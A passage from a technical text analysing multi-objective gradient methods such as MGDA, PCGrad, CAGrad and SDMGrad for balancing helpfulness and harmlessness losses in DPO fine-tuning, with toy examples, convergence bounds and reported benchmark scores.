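The equally weighted gradient $(1.5, 0.5)$ lowered the helpfulness loss at rate 6 and raised the harmlessness loss at rate 1. MGDA lowers both at rate 8/13. This protects harmlessness, but the average of the two losses now falls at rate 0.62 instead of 2.5. Part of that difference comes from MGDA's shorter update, but even with steps of equal length, the average falls only about half as fast.

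The two rates agree whenever both weights are strictly between zero and one. In that case $v$ is perpendicular to $g_1 - g_2$, because otherwise moving $v$ along the segment between the gradients would shorten it, and so $g_1 \cdot v = g_2 \cdot v$. Li and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any number of objectives in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*. They count it as a drawback, because an objective that is nearly finished and one that has barely started improve by the same amount at each small step.

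### What MGDA guarantees

Suppose both losses are smooth with constant $\ell$, and training uses exact gradients and a fixed learning rate $\eta \le 1/\ell$. No convexity is required. The argument is short, and *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) uses a version of it for updates computed separately on blocks of parameters. Let $v_k$ be the shortest combination at step $k$. Smoothness limits the error of the first-order prediction, so for each loss

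$$L_i(\theta_{k+1}) \le L_i(\theta_k) - \eta\, g_i \cdot v_k + \tfrac{1}{2}\ell\eta^2\|v_k\|^2 \le L_i(\theta_k) - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\|v_k\|^2 .$$

The last step uses $g_i \cdot v_k \ge \|v_k\|^2$ and $\ell\eta \le 1$. Adding up $K$ steps makes the intermediate losses cancel. If $L_i$ can never fall below some value $L_i^{\min}$, the total decrease is at most $L_i(\theta_0) - L_i^{\min}$, and therefore

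$$\min_{0 \le k < K} \|v_k\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\big(L_i(\theta_0) - L_i^{\min}\big)}{\eta K}} .$$

The left-hand side is the smallest Pareto stationarity gap reached so far. It shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so guaranteeing a gap of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps. Fliege and colleagues prove the same rate with a step size that the algorithm finds by repeated halving, and they note that gradient descent on a single loss has this rate too. Only one of the losses needs a lower bound. Zhang and colleagues also obtain the $1/\epsilon^2$ rate under a weaker smoothness condition, which lets $\ell$ grow with the length of the gradient. This matters because the standard condition typically fails for transformers, the networks used in language models.

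In DPO, both losses start at $\ln 2$ and can't go below zero, so with $\eta = 1/\ell$ the smallest gap is at most $\sqrt{2\ell \ln 2 / K}$. If $\ell = 1$, bringing this bound down to 0.01 takes about 14,000 steps, and halving the bound takes four times as many.

The proof also shows that neither loss ever rises, so the trained model is at least as good as the reference model on both training losses. Minimizing a weighted sum of the losses doesn't guarantee this. The guarantee requires exact gradients, and training on small batches of data provides only noisy ones.

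### What the guarantee leaves open

Neither the algorithm nor the proof uses the developer's weights $w$, so MGDA can converge to any point of the Pareto set, as *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes. For convex losses, Fliege and colleagues prove a faster rate of $1/K$, assuming that the parameters converge, but the rate applies to a sum of the losses weighted by the average of the weights MGDA used across its steps, not by $w$.

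In the earlier example with $L_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and $L_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is Pareto-optimal, and the one MGDA reaches depends on the starting point. At $\theta = -1$, increasing $\theta$ lowers both losses, and MGDA follows the shorter gradient, which belongs to $L_1$, until it approaches $\theta = 0$, where $L_1$ is zero and $L_2$ is at its highest value on the Pareto set. If MGDA starts at $\theta = 3$, it ends at $\theta = 1$, and if it starts at $\theta = 0.3$, it doesn't move. Gradient descent on the equally weighted sum ends at $\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}$ from all three starting points.

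The bound does not limit the distance from an optimum either, as the two-valley example showed. It applies to the best step so far, which may not be the last.

### The pull of the smaller gradient

MGDA can slow down badly even when the objectives don't conflict. If the gradients are perpendicular, a step for helpfulness leaves harmlessness unchanged to first order. MGDA then weights each gradient in inverse proportion to its squared length. Suppose the helpfulness gradient has length 1 and the harmlessness gradient has length 0.1. MGDA puts about 99% of the weight on harmlessness, and both losses fall at a rate of about 0.01. The equally weighted sum would lower the harmlessness loss half as fast, at 0.005, but the helpfulness loss about fifty times as fast, at 0.5.

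Le and Ta (2024), in *Toward Finding Strong Pareto Optimal Policies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attribute MGDA's premature stops to how it weights objectives. As an objective converges, its gradient shrinks, and MGDA shifts weight to it from objectives that still need improvement. Adding a constant loss stops MGDA completely, because that loss has zero gradient and receives all the weight. A DPO loss is nearly constant when all its margins are very large.

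Their two-parameter test problem has convex losses:

$$F_1 = \max(0, |x_1| - 5)^2 + x_2^2, \qquad F_2 = x_1^2 + \max(0, |x_2| - 5)^2 .$$

Both losses are zero at the origin. While $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$ stay below 5, $F_1$ depends only on $x_2$ and $F_2$ only on $x_1$, so the objectives don't interact. At $(3, 1)$ the losses are 1 and 9. With very small steps, MGDA lowers them at equal rates until $F_1$ approaches 0 and $F_2$ approaches 8. There the gradient of $F_1$ vanishes and training stalls, although moving $x_1$ to zero would reduce $F_2$ to zero without raising $F_1$. MGDA got stuck this way in Le and Ta's experiment, and switching to Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps, did not help.

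Vári-Kakas and colleagues construct a case with a steeper loss, in which the objectives again share an optimum, at $(0, 1)$:

$$L_1 = \theta_1^2 + (\theta_2 - 1)^2, \qquad L_2 = 20\left[e^{(\|\theta\|^2 - 1)^2} - 1\right].$$

The second loss is zero everywhere on the unit circle and rises sharply away from it. At the starting point $(0.8, -0.2)$, the two losses are similar, at about 2.08 and 2.16, but the gradient of $L_2$ is about eight times as long as that of $L_1$. They ran five methods with Adam and counted the steps each took to come within 0.01 of the shared optimum.

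| Method | How it weights the gradients | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | Weights from each gradient divided by its loss | 265 |
| MGDA-Normalised | MGDA on gradients rescaled to length one | 319 |
| GroupDRO | More weight to the objective with the higher loss | 823 |
| Uniform | Fixed equal weights | 1201 |
| MGDA | Shortest combination of the raw gradients | Stalled |

MGDA stalled near the circle. The gradient of $L_2$ is zero on the circle, so every point there is Pareto-stationary, including $(1, 0)$, where $L_1$ is still 2. Stopping there is consistent with MGDA's convergence guarantee, but the point where it stopped is worse on $L_1$ than the shared optimum and no better on $L_2$. Equal weighting was the slowest of the methods that finished. It finished because the gradient of $L_1$ kept moving the parameters around the circle. The test used a single starting point on a problem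 designed to expose differences in scale, so the failure of MGDA is more informative than the ranking of the other methods.

### Repairs and their costs

Le and Ta's remedy, MGDA++, leaves out any gradient shorter than a chosen threshold and finds the shortest combination of the rest. They prove that it reaches fully Pareto-optimal points for two smooth convex losses. When a loss is convex, a sufficiently small gradient indicates that the loss is nearly as low as it can go. Without convexity, a loss can have a short gradient while still far above its minimum, and MGDA++ would then leave out an objective that still needed improvement.

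MGDA-Normalised rescales both gradients to length one. GAPO, the method of Li and colleagues, can do the same. With two objectives, the update then bisects the angle between the gradients and lowers both losses unless the point is Pareto-stationary. Rescaling also gives extra influence to an objective that is already near its minimum. In the toy problem of Vári-Kakas and colleagues, this made the parameters take a detour to the circle and then zigzag along it.

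Their own method computes the weights from $g_i / L_i$ and then applies them to the raw gradients. If the lowest possible loss is about zero, $L_i / \|g_i\|$ is a rough estimate of the distance to the optimum, so the method gives more weight to the objective that seems farther from its optimum. But applying weights computed from the scaled gradients to the raw ones can lose the common descent direction. For the toy gradients with $L_1 = 1$ and $L_2 = 2$, the weights are about 0.12 and 0.88, and the update moves in the direction $(0.39, -0.88)$, which raises the helpfulness loss at a rate of about 1.56. The method might still do better over a whole run, but it no longer has MGDA's assurance that neither loss will rise.

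None of these repairs helps when the model is at its starting point and the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. For the earlier pair of answers with opposite labels, the weights $\lambda_1 = \sigma(m)$ and $\lambda_2 = \sigma(-m)$ cancel the gradients at every margin $m$, so MGDA's update is always zero and the model stays at the reference model, where $m = 0$. The gradients there have equal lengths and the losses are equal, so normalising the gradients or dividing them by the losses still gives a zero update.

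### Projecting conflicting gradients

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* introduced PCGrad, which edits the gradients instead of searching for weights. If $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is negative, PCGrad subtracts from each gradient its component along the other, so that $g_1$ becomes $g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2$, and then adds the results. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are. In the toy model, $(4, 0)$ becomes $(2, 2)$ and $(-1, 1)$ becomes $(0, 1)$. A step down their sum, $(2, 3)$, lowers the helpfulness loss at rate 8 and the harmlessness loss at rate 1. Halving the update to make it comparable with the equally weighted average gives rates of 4 and 0.5, so PCGrad makes much more progress on helpfulness than MGDA does, and slightly less on harmlessness. It also avoids the bias towards small gradients, because when one gradient is zero it follows the other. For two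 convex losses whose sum is smooth, with a small enough step size, the paper proves that PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the sum or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. At such a point both projected gradients are zero, so PCGrad also stays at the reference model on the oppositely labelled pair.

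## Keeping the update close to a reference objective's gradient

MGDA's update does not depend on the weights $w$ that the developer chose, so those weights have no influence on where training ends. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* introduced in 2021, brings them back through a reference objective. Here the reference objective is the weighted sum $L_w$, with gradient $g_0 = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2$. CAGrad looks for the update that does most for the worse-off loss, but only among updates close to $g_0$:

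$$\max_d \; \min_{i=1,2} \; g_i \cdot d \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\| .$$

Training subtracts $\eta d$ from the parameters, so $g_i \cdot d$ is the rate at which loss $i$ falls. The correction radius $c$ sets how far $d$ can be from $g_0$, as a fraction of $g_0$'s length. At $c = 0$ the only allowed update is $g_0$, so training is ordinary gradient descent on the weighted sum.

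The original paper used the plain average of the losses as the reference in its experiments and left other choices to future work, although its convergence proof covered them. Chen and colleagues later used a weighted sum of DPO losses, with weights set by the user.

### From the constraint to an update

As with MGDA, a search over billions of parameters reduces to a search over a few weights. Let $p$ be any non-negative weights that sum to one, and let $g_p = p_1 g_1 + p_2 g_2$. Every allowed $d$ satisfies

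$$\min_i\, g_i \cdot d \;\le\; g_p \cdot d \;=\; g_p \cdot g_0 + g_p \cdot (d - g_0) \;\le\; g_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|g_p\| .$$

The first step holds because a minimum can't exceed a weighted average, and the last step uses the constraint. Each $p$ therefore gives a ceiling on the worst-case rate. The dual problem is to find the lowest ceiling:

$$\min_p \; F(p), \qquad F(p) = g_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|g_p\| .$$

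If $g_p$ is not zero at the minimum, the update that reaches this ceiling starts at $g_0$ and goes the full permitted distance in the direction of $g_p$:

$$d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{g_p}{\|g_p\|} .$$

Shifting a little weight from $p$ towards objective $i$ changes $F$ at the rate $(g_i - g_p) \cdot d$, which can't be negative when $p$ minimizes $F$. So $g_i \cdot d \ge g_p \cdot d = F(p)$ for both losses.

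The developer's weights $w$ fix the centre of the allowed region, and the weights $p$ determine only the direction of the move from that centre.

In the toy model with equal weights, $g_1 = (4,0)$, $g_2 = (-1,1)$ and $g_0 = (1.5, 0.5)$, which has length about 1.58. With $c = 0.5$ the correction has length 0.79. $F$ is lowest at $p_1 = 0$, so the whole correction goes to harmlessness:

$$d \approx (1.5, 0.5) + 0.79\,\frac{(-1,1)}{\sqrt 2} \approx (0.94, 1.06).$$

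The helpfulness loss now falls at rate 3.76 and the harmlessness loss at rate 0.12. Other values of $c$ give the following rates, where a negative rate means the loss rises.

| $c$ | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | −1.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.4 | 4.21 | −0.11 | 2.05 |
| 0.5 | 3.76 | 0.12 | 1.94 |
| 0.8 | 2.42 | 0.79 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.24 | 1.38 |

A larger radius helps harmlessness but hurts the average. At $c = 0.4$ the correction is too short, and the harmlessness loss still rises slightly. It stops rising at $c = 1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$, but that threshold depends on the gradients, so it changes from step to step.

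The original paper notes that CAGrad turns into MGDA as $c$ grows without limit. In the toy model, the update's direction first matches MGDA's at $c \approx 1.04$, where both losses fall at rate 4/3. For larger $c$, the update differs from MGDA's only in length.

### Why the reference loss falls

Squaring both sides of the constraint gives $\|d\|^2 - 2\,d \cdot g_0 + \|g_0\|^2 \le c^2\|g_0\|^2$, or

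$$2\, d \cdot g_0 \;\ge\; \|d\|^2 + (1 - c^2)\,\|g_0\|^2 .$$

Suppose $L_w$ is smooth with constant $\ell$, and the learning rate is at most $1/\ell$. The smoothness bound from earlier then gives

$$L_w(\theta - \eta d) \;\le\; L_w(\theta) - \eta\, g_0 \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\ell\eta^2\|d\|^2 \;\le\; L_w(\theta) - \tfrac{\eta}{2}(1 - c^2)\,\|g_0\|^2 .$$

In the second step, $\ell\eta \le 1$ makes the error term at most $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|d\|^2$, and the $\|d\|^2$ in the previous inequality cancels it. For $c$ below 1, each step therefore lowers the reference loss unless $g_0$ is already zero. Adding up $K$ steps, with $L_w^{\min}$ a lower bound on $L_w$, gives

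$$\min_{0 \le k < K} \|g_0(\theta_k)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\big(L_w(\theta_0) - L_w^{\min}\big)}{\eta\,(1 - c^2)\,K} .$$

With $c = 0$ this is the usual bound for gradient descent. A positive $c$ multiplies the number of steps in the guarantee by $1/(1-c^2)$, which is about 1.2 at $c = 0.4$, 2.8 at $c = 0.8$ and 50 at $c = 0.99$. In the earlier DPO example, MGDA's bound reached 0.01 after about 14,000 steps. With the same settings, CAGrad's bound guarantees a point with $\|g_0\| \le 0.01$ after about 16,500 steps at $c = 0.4$ and 38,500 at $c = 0.8$. These are worst-case figures, and a real run may need far fewer steps.

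The same inequality limits the angle between the update and the reference gradient. For any two numbers, $a^2 + b^2 \ge 2ab$, so the right-hand side is at least $2\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\|d\|\,\|g_0\|$. The cosine of the angle is then at least $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, so the angle is at most $\arcsin c$. This limit is about 24 degrees at $c = 0.4$, 30 degrees at $c = 0.5$ and 53 degrees at $c = 0.8$. The toy update at $c = 0.5$ lies 29.9 degrees from $g_0$, just under the limit.

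Any rule that picks an update from the allowed region has the same guarantee, even one that picks at random, because the proof doesn't use the fact that $d$ maximises the worst-case rate. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* uses this to save computation when there are many objectives. At each step, its faster version computes separate gradients for only a random subset of the objectives and treats the rest as one group. The constraint is unchanged, so the theorem still holds. On ten simulated robot tasks, sampling four per step cut the update time from 10.3 to 4.8 seconds, with a success rate of 0.82 instead of 0.83. Chen and colleagues rely on the same freedom to choose the update when they clip the correction in RACO, their version of CAGrad for language models.

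### Where training can stop

The bound on the sum of $\|g_0\|^2$ holds however long training runs, so $g_0$ must shrink to zero. Any point the parameters converge to is therefore a stationary point of $L_w$. It is also Pareto-stationary, because the gradients cancel under the weights $w$. If neither gradient is zero there, no other weights make them cancel, so the model ends at the trade-off the developer asked for. CAGrad thus rules out the earlier case in which a developer wanted equal weights and got a model that was stationary for a 95-to-5 split.

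CAGrad ends at different points from MGDA in several of the earlier examples. With $L_1 = \tfrac12\theta^2$ and $L_2 = \tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, MGDA stopped at 0, 0.3 or 1 depending on the starting point, while CAGrad with equal weights and $c < 1$ always ends at $\tfrac12$. With $L_2 = x^2$ and $L_1 = (x-1)^2 + y^2$, MGDA could stop at $x = 0$, $y = 5$. The reference gradient is not zero there, so CAGrad continues to $x = \tfrac12$, $y = 0$.

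Training also no longer gets stuck on the single pair of answers with opposite labels. The pair's two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so every update along their common line raises one loss. The shortest update the constraint allows, $d = (1-c)\,g_0$, raises that loss least. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the DPO margin rises from 0 towards $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, the same value that gradient descent on the weighted sum reaches. At $c = 0.4$, each step is 60% as long as the plain gradient step from the same margin.

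But plain gradient descent on $L_w$ also reaches stationary points of $L_w$. The theorem therefore gives CAGrad no better class of end points than the weighted sum has, and the theorem's bound on the number of steps is worse. The original paper describes the end point as a minimum of the average loss, but the proof shows only that the gradient is zero, so without convexity the point could be a poor local minimum or a saddle. In the two-valley example, plain descent on the weighted sum could get stuck in the worse valley. With only one parameter, CAGrad's update always has the same sign as $g_0$, so CAGrad can change only the speed of descent and, with small steps, stops at the same place.

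The case for CAGrad over a weighted sum therefore depends on the path it takes during optimisation. The original CAGrad paper tested this on a two-parameter problem whose average loss has a steep, narrow valley. Gradient descent with Adam got stuck from two of five starting points, because one loss had a much larger gradient and the parameters jumped back and forth between the valley's walls. CAGrad damped this movement and reached the minimum of the average loss. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (Hassanpour, Janjua and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with five starting points, some of them new, and CAGrad reached the global minimum from all five.

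Plain descent's failures there are consistent with its convergence theorem. The test losses contain logarithms cut off just short of where they would diverge, so the gradient changes far too abruptly for any practical learning rate to satisfy $\eta \le 1/\ell$. The theorem also covers plain gradient steps, not Adam. For the same reasons, it does not explain CAGrad's success on this problem.

### A correction radius of one or more

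At $c \ge 1$ the allowed region includes the zero vector. A zero update leaves both losses unchanged, so the best worst-case rate of decrease can't be negative, and to first order neither loss rises. However, training can now stop where $g_0$ is not zero. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* proves only that the points where CAGrad stops are Pareto-stationary, as are the points MGDA reaches. On the oppositely labelled pair, no update along the line of the gradients is better than zero, so the model stays at the reference model, as it does under MGDA.

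For $c > 1$ the paper also gives a convergence result, which needs step sizes that shrink along with $g_p$. If both losses are smooth with constant $\ell$, the step size $\eta = \|g_p\| / (\ell c \|g_0\|)$ lowers each loss by at least

$$\frac{c-1}{2\ell c}\,\|g_p\|^2 .$$

Summing this over the run shows that $\|g_p\|$ goes to zero, and so does the Pareto stationarity gap. The paper's theorem is wrong as stated because it allows a larger step, with $c - 1$ in place of $c$ in the formula for $\eta$. If both losses are $\tfrac12\ell\theta^2$, the largest step it allows multiplies $\theta$ by $-2/(c-1)$, so training diverges for any $c$ between 1 and 3.

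At $c = 1$, the guaranteed decrease is zero in both results. Just below 1, CAGrad's guarantee about the reference objective still holds, but the bound is too loose to be of much use for a run of realistic length.

### What different radii did in practice

The original authors trained networks on two image datasets with nine values of $c$, from 0.1 to 0.9, and reported scores for four of those values. NYU-v2 has indoor scenes and three tasks, and CityScapes has street scenes and two tasks. The score is the average percentage by which the shared network did worse than separate networks trained for each task, so lower is better, and a negative score means the shared network did better on average.

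| Method | NYU-v2 | CityScapes |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss ($c = 0$) | 5.59 | 22.60 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.2$ | 1.55 | 13.69 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.4$ | 0.20 | 11.64 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.6$ | −1.36 | 11.46 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.8$ | −2.29 | 10.74 |
| MGDA | 1.38 | 44.14 |

All four radii scored better than training on the average loss, and the scores improved as $c$ rose, even though a larger $c$ worsens the convergence bound. MGDA was far behind on CityScapes, so staying close to the reference gradient mattered there. The authors chose the $c$ with the lowest average training loss, which was 0.4 on NYU-v2, although 0.8 scored better on the test images. The score weighs tasks differently from the average loss, so the best radius can differ between them.

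CAGrad also takes longer steps when the gradients agree. If they are identical, the update is $(1+c)\,g_0$, which amounts to a higher learning rate. The CAGrad paper does not test plain descent with a higher rate, but doubling the rate for PCGrad on NYU-v2 worsened its score from 3.97 to 8.12. Longer steps alone therefore seem unlikely to explain the gains.

In a separate test, a small network classified a digit and an item of clothing in the same image. The average training loss was lowest at $c = 0.2$, and the results moved from those of gradient descent towards those of MGDA as $c$ increased to 10. Different values of $c$ below 1 led to different final losses, which the theorem permits because a non-convex $L_w$ can have many stationary points.

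For language models, Chen and colleagues set the radius to 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for instruction-tuned Gemma, and 0.8 for base models. They chose these values with a sweep for each model family. The theory quantifies the downside of a larger radius but gives no way to calculate the best one.

### Limiting the angle instead of the distance

CAGrad's ball constrains the update's length and direction together, so it excludes an update that differs too much from $g_0$ in either. ConicGrad, by Hassanpour and colleagues, limits only the angle between $d$ and $g_0$, requiring its cosine to be at least $c$. Unlike in CAGrad, a larger $c$ is therefore stricter. At $c = 0.5$, ConicGrad allows angles up to 60 degrees, while CAGrad allows up to 30.

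Limiting the angle can't guarantee progress unless the update's length is also controlled. Hassanpour and colleagues rescale the update to the length of $g_0$. If the rescaled update lies in the cone and $\eta \le 1/\ell$, the smoothness bound shows that the reference loss falls by at least $\eta(c - \tfrac12)\|g_0\|^2$. This lower bound is positive only when $c$ is above one half, though smaller learning rates would allow wider cones.

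However, the closed-form update in their paper does not always lie in the cone. It multiplies a mixture of the gradients by the inverse of the matrix $c^2\|g_0\|^2 I - g_0 g_0^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. If $c < 1$ and the mixture is $g_0$ itself, the result is a negative multiple of $g_0$, so subtracting it would raise the reference loss. The descent guarantee depends on the stated constraint, which this formula does not enforce.

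### A penalty instead of a limit

Xiao, Ban and Ji (2023), in *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning*, replace the hard limit with a term that favours agreement with $g_0$. Their method, SDMGrad, solves

$$\max_d \; \min_i \; g_i \cdot d \;-\; \tfrac12\|d\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\, g_0 \cdot d ,$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ is a single number that sets the strength of the pull towards $g_0$, unrelated to the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ used earlier. For fixed weights $p$, the best update is $d = g_p + \lambda g_0$, and the dual problem picks the $p$ that makes this vector shortest. CAGrad's formula contains a product and a ratio of gradient lengths, which are hard to estimate without bias from small batches of data. SDMGrad's formula avoids both, and this was the main reason for the change.

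In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues divide the update by $1 + \lambda$ to keep its size stable. The result is a convex combination of the gradients with weights

$$q_i = \frac{p_i + \lambda w_i}{1 + \lambda} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\, w_i .$$

Since $p$ can be any set of weights, $q$ can be any set of weights that meets these minimums. SDMGrad is therefore MGDA with a minimum weight for each objective. At $\lambda = 0$ the minimums are zero, and the method is MGDA. As $\lambda$ grows, the minimums approach $w$ and the rescaled update approaches $g_0$.

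MGDA gave helpfulness a weight of $3/13 \approx 0.23$ in the toy model. With equal $w$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, the floor on that weight is 0.12, so the rescaled update equals MGDA's. At $\lambda = 1$ the floor rises to 0.25, the update becomes $(0.25, 0.75)$, and the helpfulness and harmlessness losses fall at rates 1 and 0.5. Above $\lambda = 2$ the harmlessness loss rises.

With a fixed $\lambda$, training does not reach a stationary point of the reference objective. Xiao and colleagues prove that $g_p + \lambda g_0$ tends to zero and conclude that the limit is Pareto-stationary. The floors narrow this result, because the weights that cancel the gradients can't fall below them. With equal $w$ and $\lambda = 1$, each implied weight lies between 0.25 and 0.75. In MGDA, a loss with zero gradient can take all the weight and stop training early, but the floors prevent this.

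On the oppositely labelled pair with a helpfulness weight of 0.8, SDMGrad's fixed penalty stops training before the model reaches the developer's chosen trade-off. The gradients cancel when helpfulness has weight $\sigma(m)$, which is 0.5 at the reference model. With $\lambda = 1$, the minimum weights are 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, so equal weights are allowed and the model never moves. With $\lambda = 4$, the minimum helpfulness weight is 0.64, and training stops at $m \approx 0.58$, less than half the margin of 1.39 that CAGrad reaches for any $c$ below 1. The methods differ because CAGrad's allowed region shrinks along with $g_0$, while SDMGrad's correction can stay large enough to cancel $g_0$.

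To reach a stationary point of $L_w$, $\lambda$ has to grow with the planned length of training. Xiao and colleagues set it proportional to the square root of the number of steps. Their argument starts from

$$\lambda^2\|g_0\|^2 \;\le\; 2\,\|g_p + \lambda g_0\|^2 + 2\,\|g_p\|^2 .$$

If the gradients are bounded, the last term vanishes as $\lambda$ grows because it is divided by $\lambda^2$, and their main theorem controls the other term. But when $\lambda$ is that large, the update is close to plain gradient descent and does little to protect the worse-off loss.

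The best results came from a small penalty. On the same score as before, $\lambda = 0.3$ gave −4.84 on NYU-v2 and 7.79 on CityScapes, while $\lambda = 10$ gave 1.82 and 18.36, much closer to the results of training on the average loss. The scores at $\lambda = 0.3$ look better than CAGrad's, but the comparison is uneven because Xiao and colleagues report the value of $\lambda$ that did best on the test images, whereas CAGrad's $c$ was chosen by training loss. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the theory guarantees only Pareto-stationarity.

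## Which kinds of drift are bounded, and the choice of reference

CAGrad's correction radius $c$ limits how far each update can drift from the reference gradient. Developers usually care more about two other kinds of drift. The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness can move away from the chosen weights $w$, and the model's answers can move away from the reference model's. The radius controls the balance only once training is close to converging, and it doesn't limit the distance from the reference model.

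### What the radius limits

The constraint $\|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$ holds at every step, whatever the current balance between the objectives. For $c$ below 1, $g_0 = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2$ also tends to zero, which ties the end point to $w$, but after a finite run the match is only approximate. The weights that would cancel two exactly opposed gradients put $\lambda_1 = \|g_2\| / (\|g_1\| + \|g_2\|)$ on helpfulness. The lengths of $w_1 g_1$ and $w_2 g_2$ can differ by at most $\|g_0\|$, which gives

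$$|\lambda_1 - w_1| \;\le\; \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_1\| + \|g_2\|} .$$

If $\|g_0\| = 0.01$ and the two gradients' lengths add up to 0.2, the implied weight is within 0.05 of the chosen one. If both gradients are also tiny, the bound is too weak to be useful.

Distance from the reference model is another matter. One CAGrad step moves the parameters by at most $\eta(1+c)\|g_0\|$. Adding up $K$ steps and using the earlier bound on the sum of $\|g_0\|^2$ gives

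$$\|\theta_K - \theta_0\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{1-c}\; 2\eta K \big(L_w(\theta_0) - L_w^{\min}\big)} ,$$

which grows without limit as training continues. This is true even at $c = 0$, where every update equals the reference gradient. Take a pair of answers whose two labels agree. Both DPO losses are $-\log\sigma(m)$, so both keep falling as the margin $m$ grows, and no finite margin is the minimum. With a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.1, a margin of 3 means that the model has shifted the log-odds between the two answers by 30, a factor of about ten trillion in their relative probability. The convergence theorem counts all of this as progress.

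### How much one objective can lose

With $c$ below 1 and small enough steps, CAGrad never raises the weighted loss, and neither does plain gradient descent on that loss. This limits the damage to each objective. After any number of steps $k$,

$$w_1 L_1(\theta_k) + w_2 L_2(\theta_k) \;\le\; w_1 L_1(\theta_0) + w_2 L_2(\theta_0),$$

and rearranging gives

$$L_2(\theta_k) - L_2(\theta_0) \;\le\; \frac{w_1}{w_2}\,\big(L_1(\theta_0) - L_1(\theta_k)\big).$$

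The harmlessness loss can therefore rise by at most the fall in the helpfulness loss times the ratio of the helpfulness weight to the harmlessness weight. A DPO loss starts at $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ and can't go below zero. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the harmlessness loss can rise by at most $4 \times 0.693 \approx 2.77$, to 3.47, which is five times its starting value. On a single pair, that loss corresponds to a margin of about −3.4. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the safer answer then has a 1 in 32 chance of winning the comparison, down from 1 in 2.

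The limit depends heavily on the ratio of the weights. With equal weights, the harmlessness loss can rise by at most 0.69, but with a 95-to-5 split in favour of helpfulness it can rise by up to 13.2. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the helpfulness loss can rise by only 0.17. Actual losses can stay well inside these limits. On the oppositely labelled pair from earlier, training with a helpfulness weight of 0.8 ends at a margin of 1.39 in favour of complying. At that point the harmlessness loss has risen by 0.92 and the helpfulness loss has fallen by 0.47.

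MGDA with exact gradients guarantees that neither loss rises. But each loss is an average over the training data, so neither method's guarantee covers individual pairs.

### Why small deviations can grow

Suppose two runs start from the same model. One follows $g_0$ exactly, and the other uses updates within the radius. Their first steps differ by at most $\eta c\|g_0\|$, but from then on the runs compute gradients at different points, and the shape of the loss can pull them further apart. With equal weights, take

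$$L_1 = R - \tfrac12 y, \qquad L_2 = R + \tfrac12 y, \qquad R = \tfrac12 x^2 - \tfrac12 y^2 + \tfrac14 y^4 .$$

The weighted loss is $R$, which has minima at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ and a saddle point between them at the origin. From $(1, 0)$, plain gradient descent moves straight toward the saddle and $y$ stays at zero. Any positive $c$ permits a tiny $y$ component in the first update. While $y$ is small, each later gradient step multiplies it by about $1 + \eta$, and the run ends at $y = 1$ or $y = -1$, depending on the sign of that first component. At $y = 1$ the helpfulness loss is −0.75 and the harmlessness loss is 0.25, and at $y = -1$ the two values swap.

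The equally weighted gradients cancel at both minima, so each minimum satisfies CAGrad's guarantee. Yet a tiny deviation determined which objective came out ahead. If $R$ were convex with a single minimum, both runs would end there and the early difference would vanish. Whether small deviations matter therefore depends on the reference loss as well as on $c$.

### Taking harmlessness alone as the reference

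A developer who cannot accept any rise in the harmlessness loss $L_2$ could set $w_2 = 1$, which makes $g_2$ the reference gradient. The proof in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* then applies to $L_2$, so for $c < 1$ each sufficiently small step lowers $L_2$ as long as $g_2 \neq 0$.

The update must stay inside the ball around $g_2$, so it may be forced to raise the helpfulness loss. If $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients, the ball contains an update that does not raise this loss to first order only if $c \ge -\cos\phi$. At $c = 0.4$, this condition holds for angles up to about 114 degrees. The toy gradients $g_1 = (4,0)$ and $g_2 = (-1,1)$ are 135 degrees apart, so $c$ must be at least 0.71.

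The ball also shrinks with $g_2$, so once the harmlessness gradient vanishes, the only permitted update is zero, even if helpfulness could still improve without worsening harmlessness. If training on the earlier example, $L_2 = x^2$ and $L_1 = (x-1)^2 + y^2$, starts from $(2, 5)$ with $c = 0.4$, updates stay within about 24 degrees of the harmlessness gradient. By the time $x$ reaches zero, $y$ can have fallen only to about 4.13. Training stops there with a helpfulness loss of at least 18, although setting $y = 0$ would cut it to 1 without changing the harmlessness loss.

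DPO gradients shrink as the margins grow, so the model can learn less about helpfulness as it gets better at ranking the harmlessness pairs.

### Half-spaces and barriers

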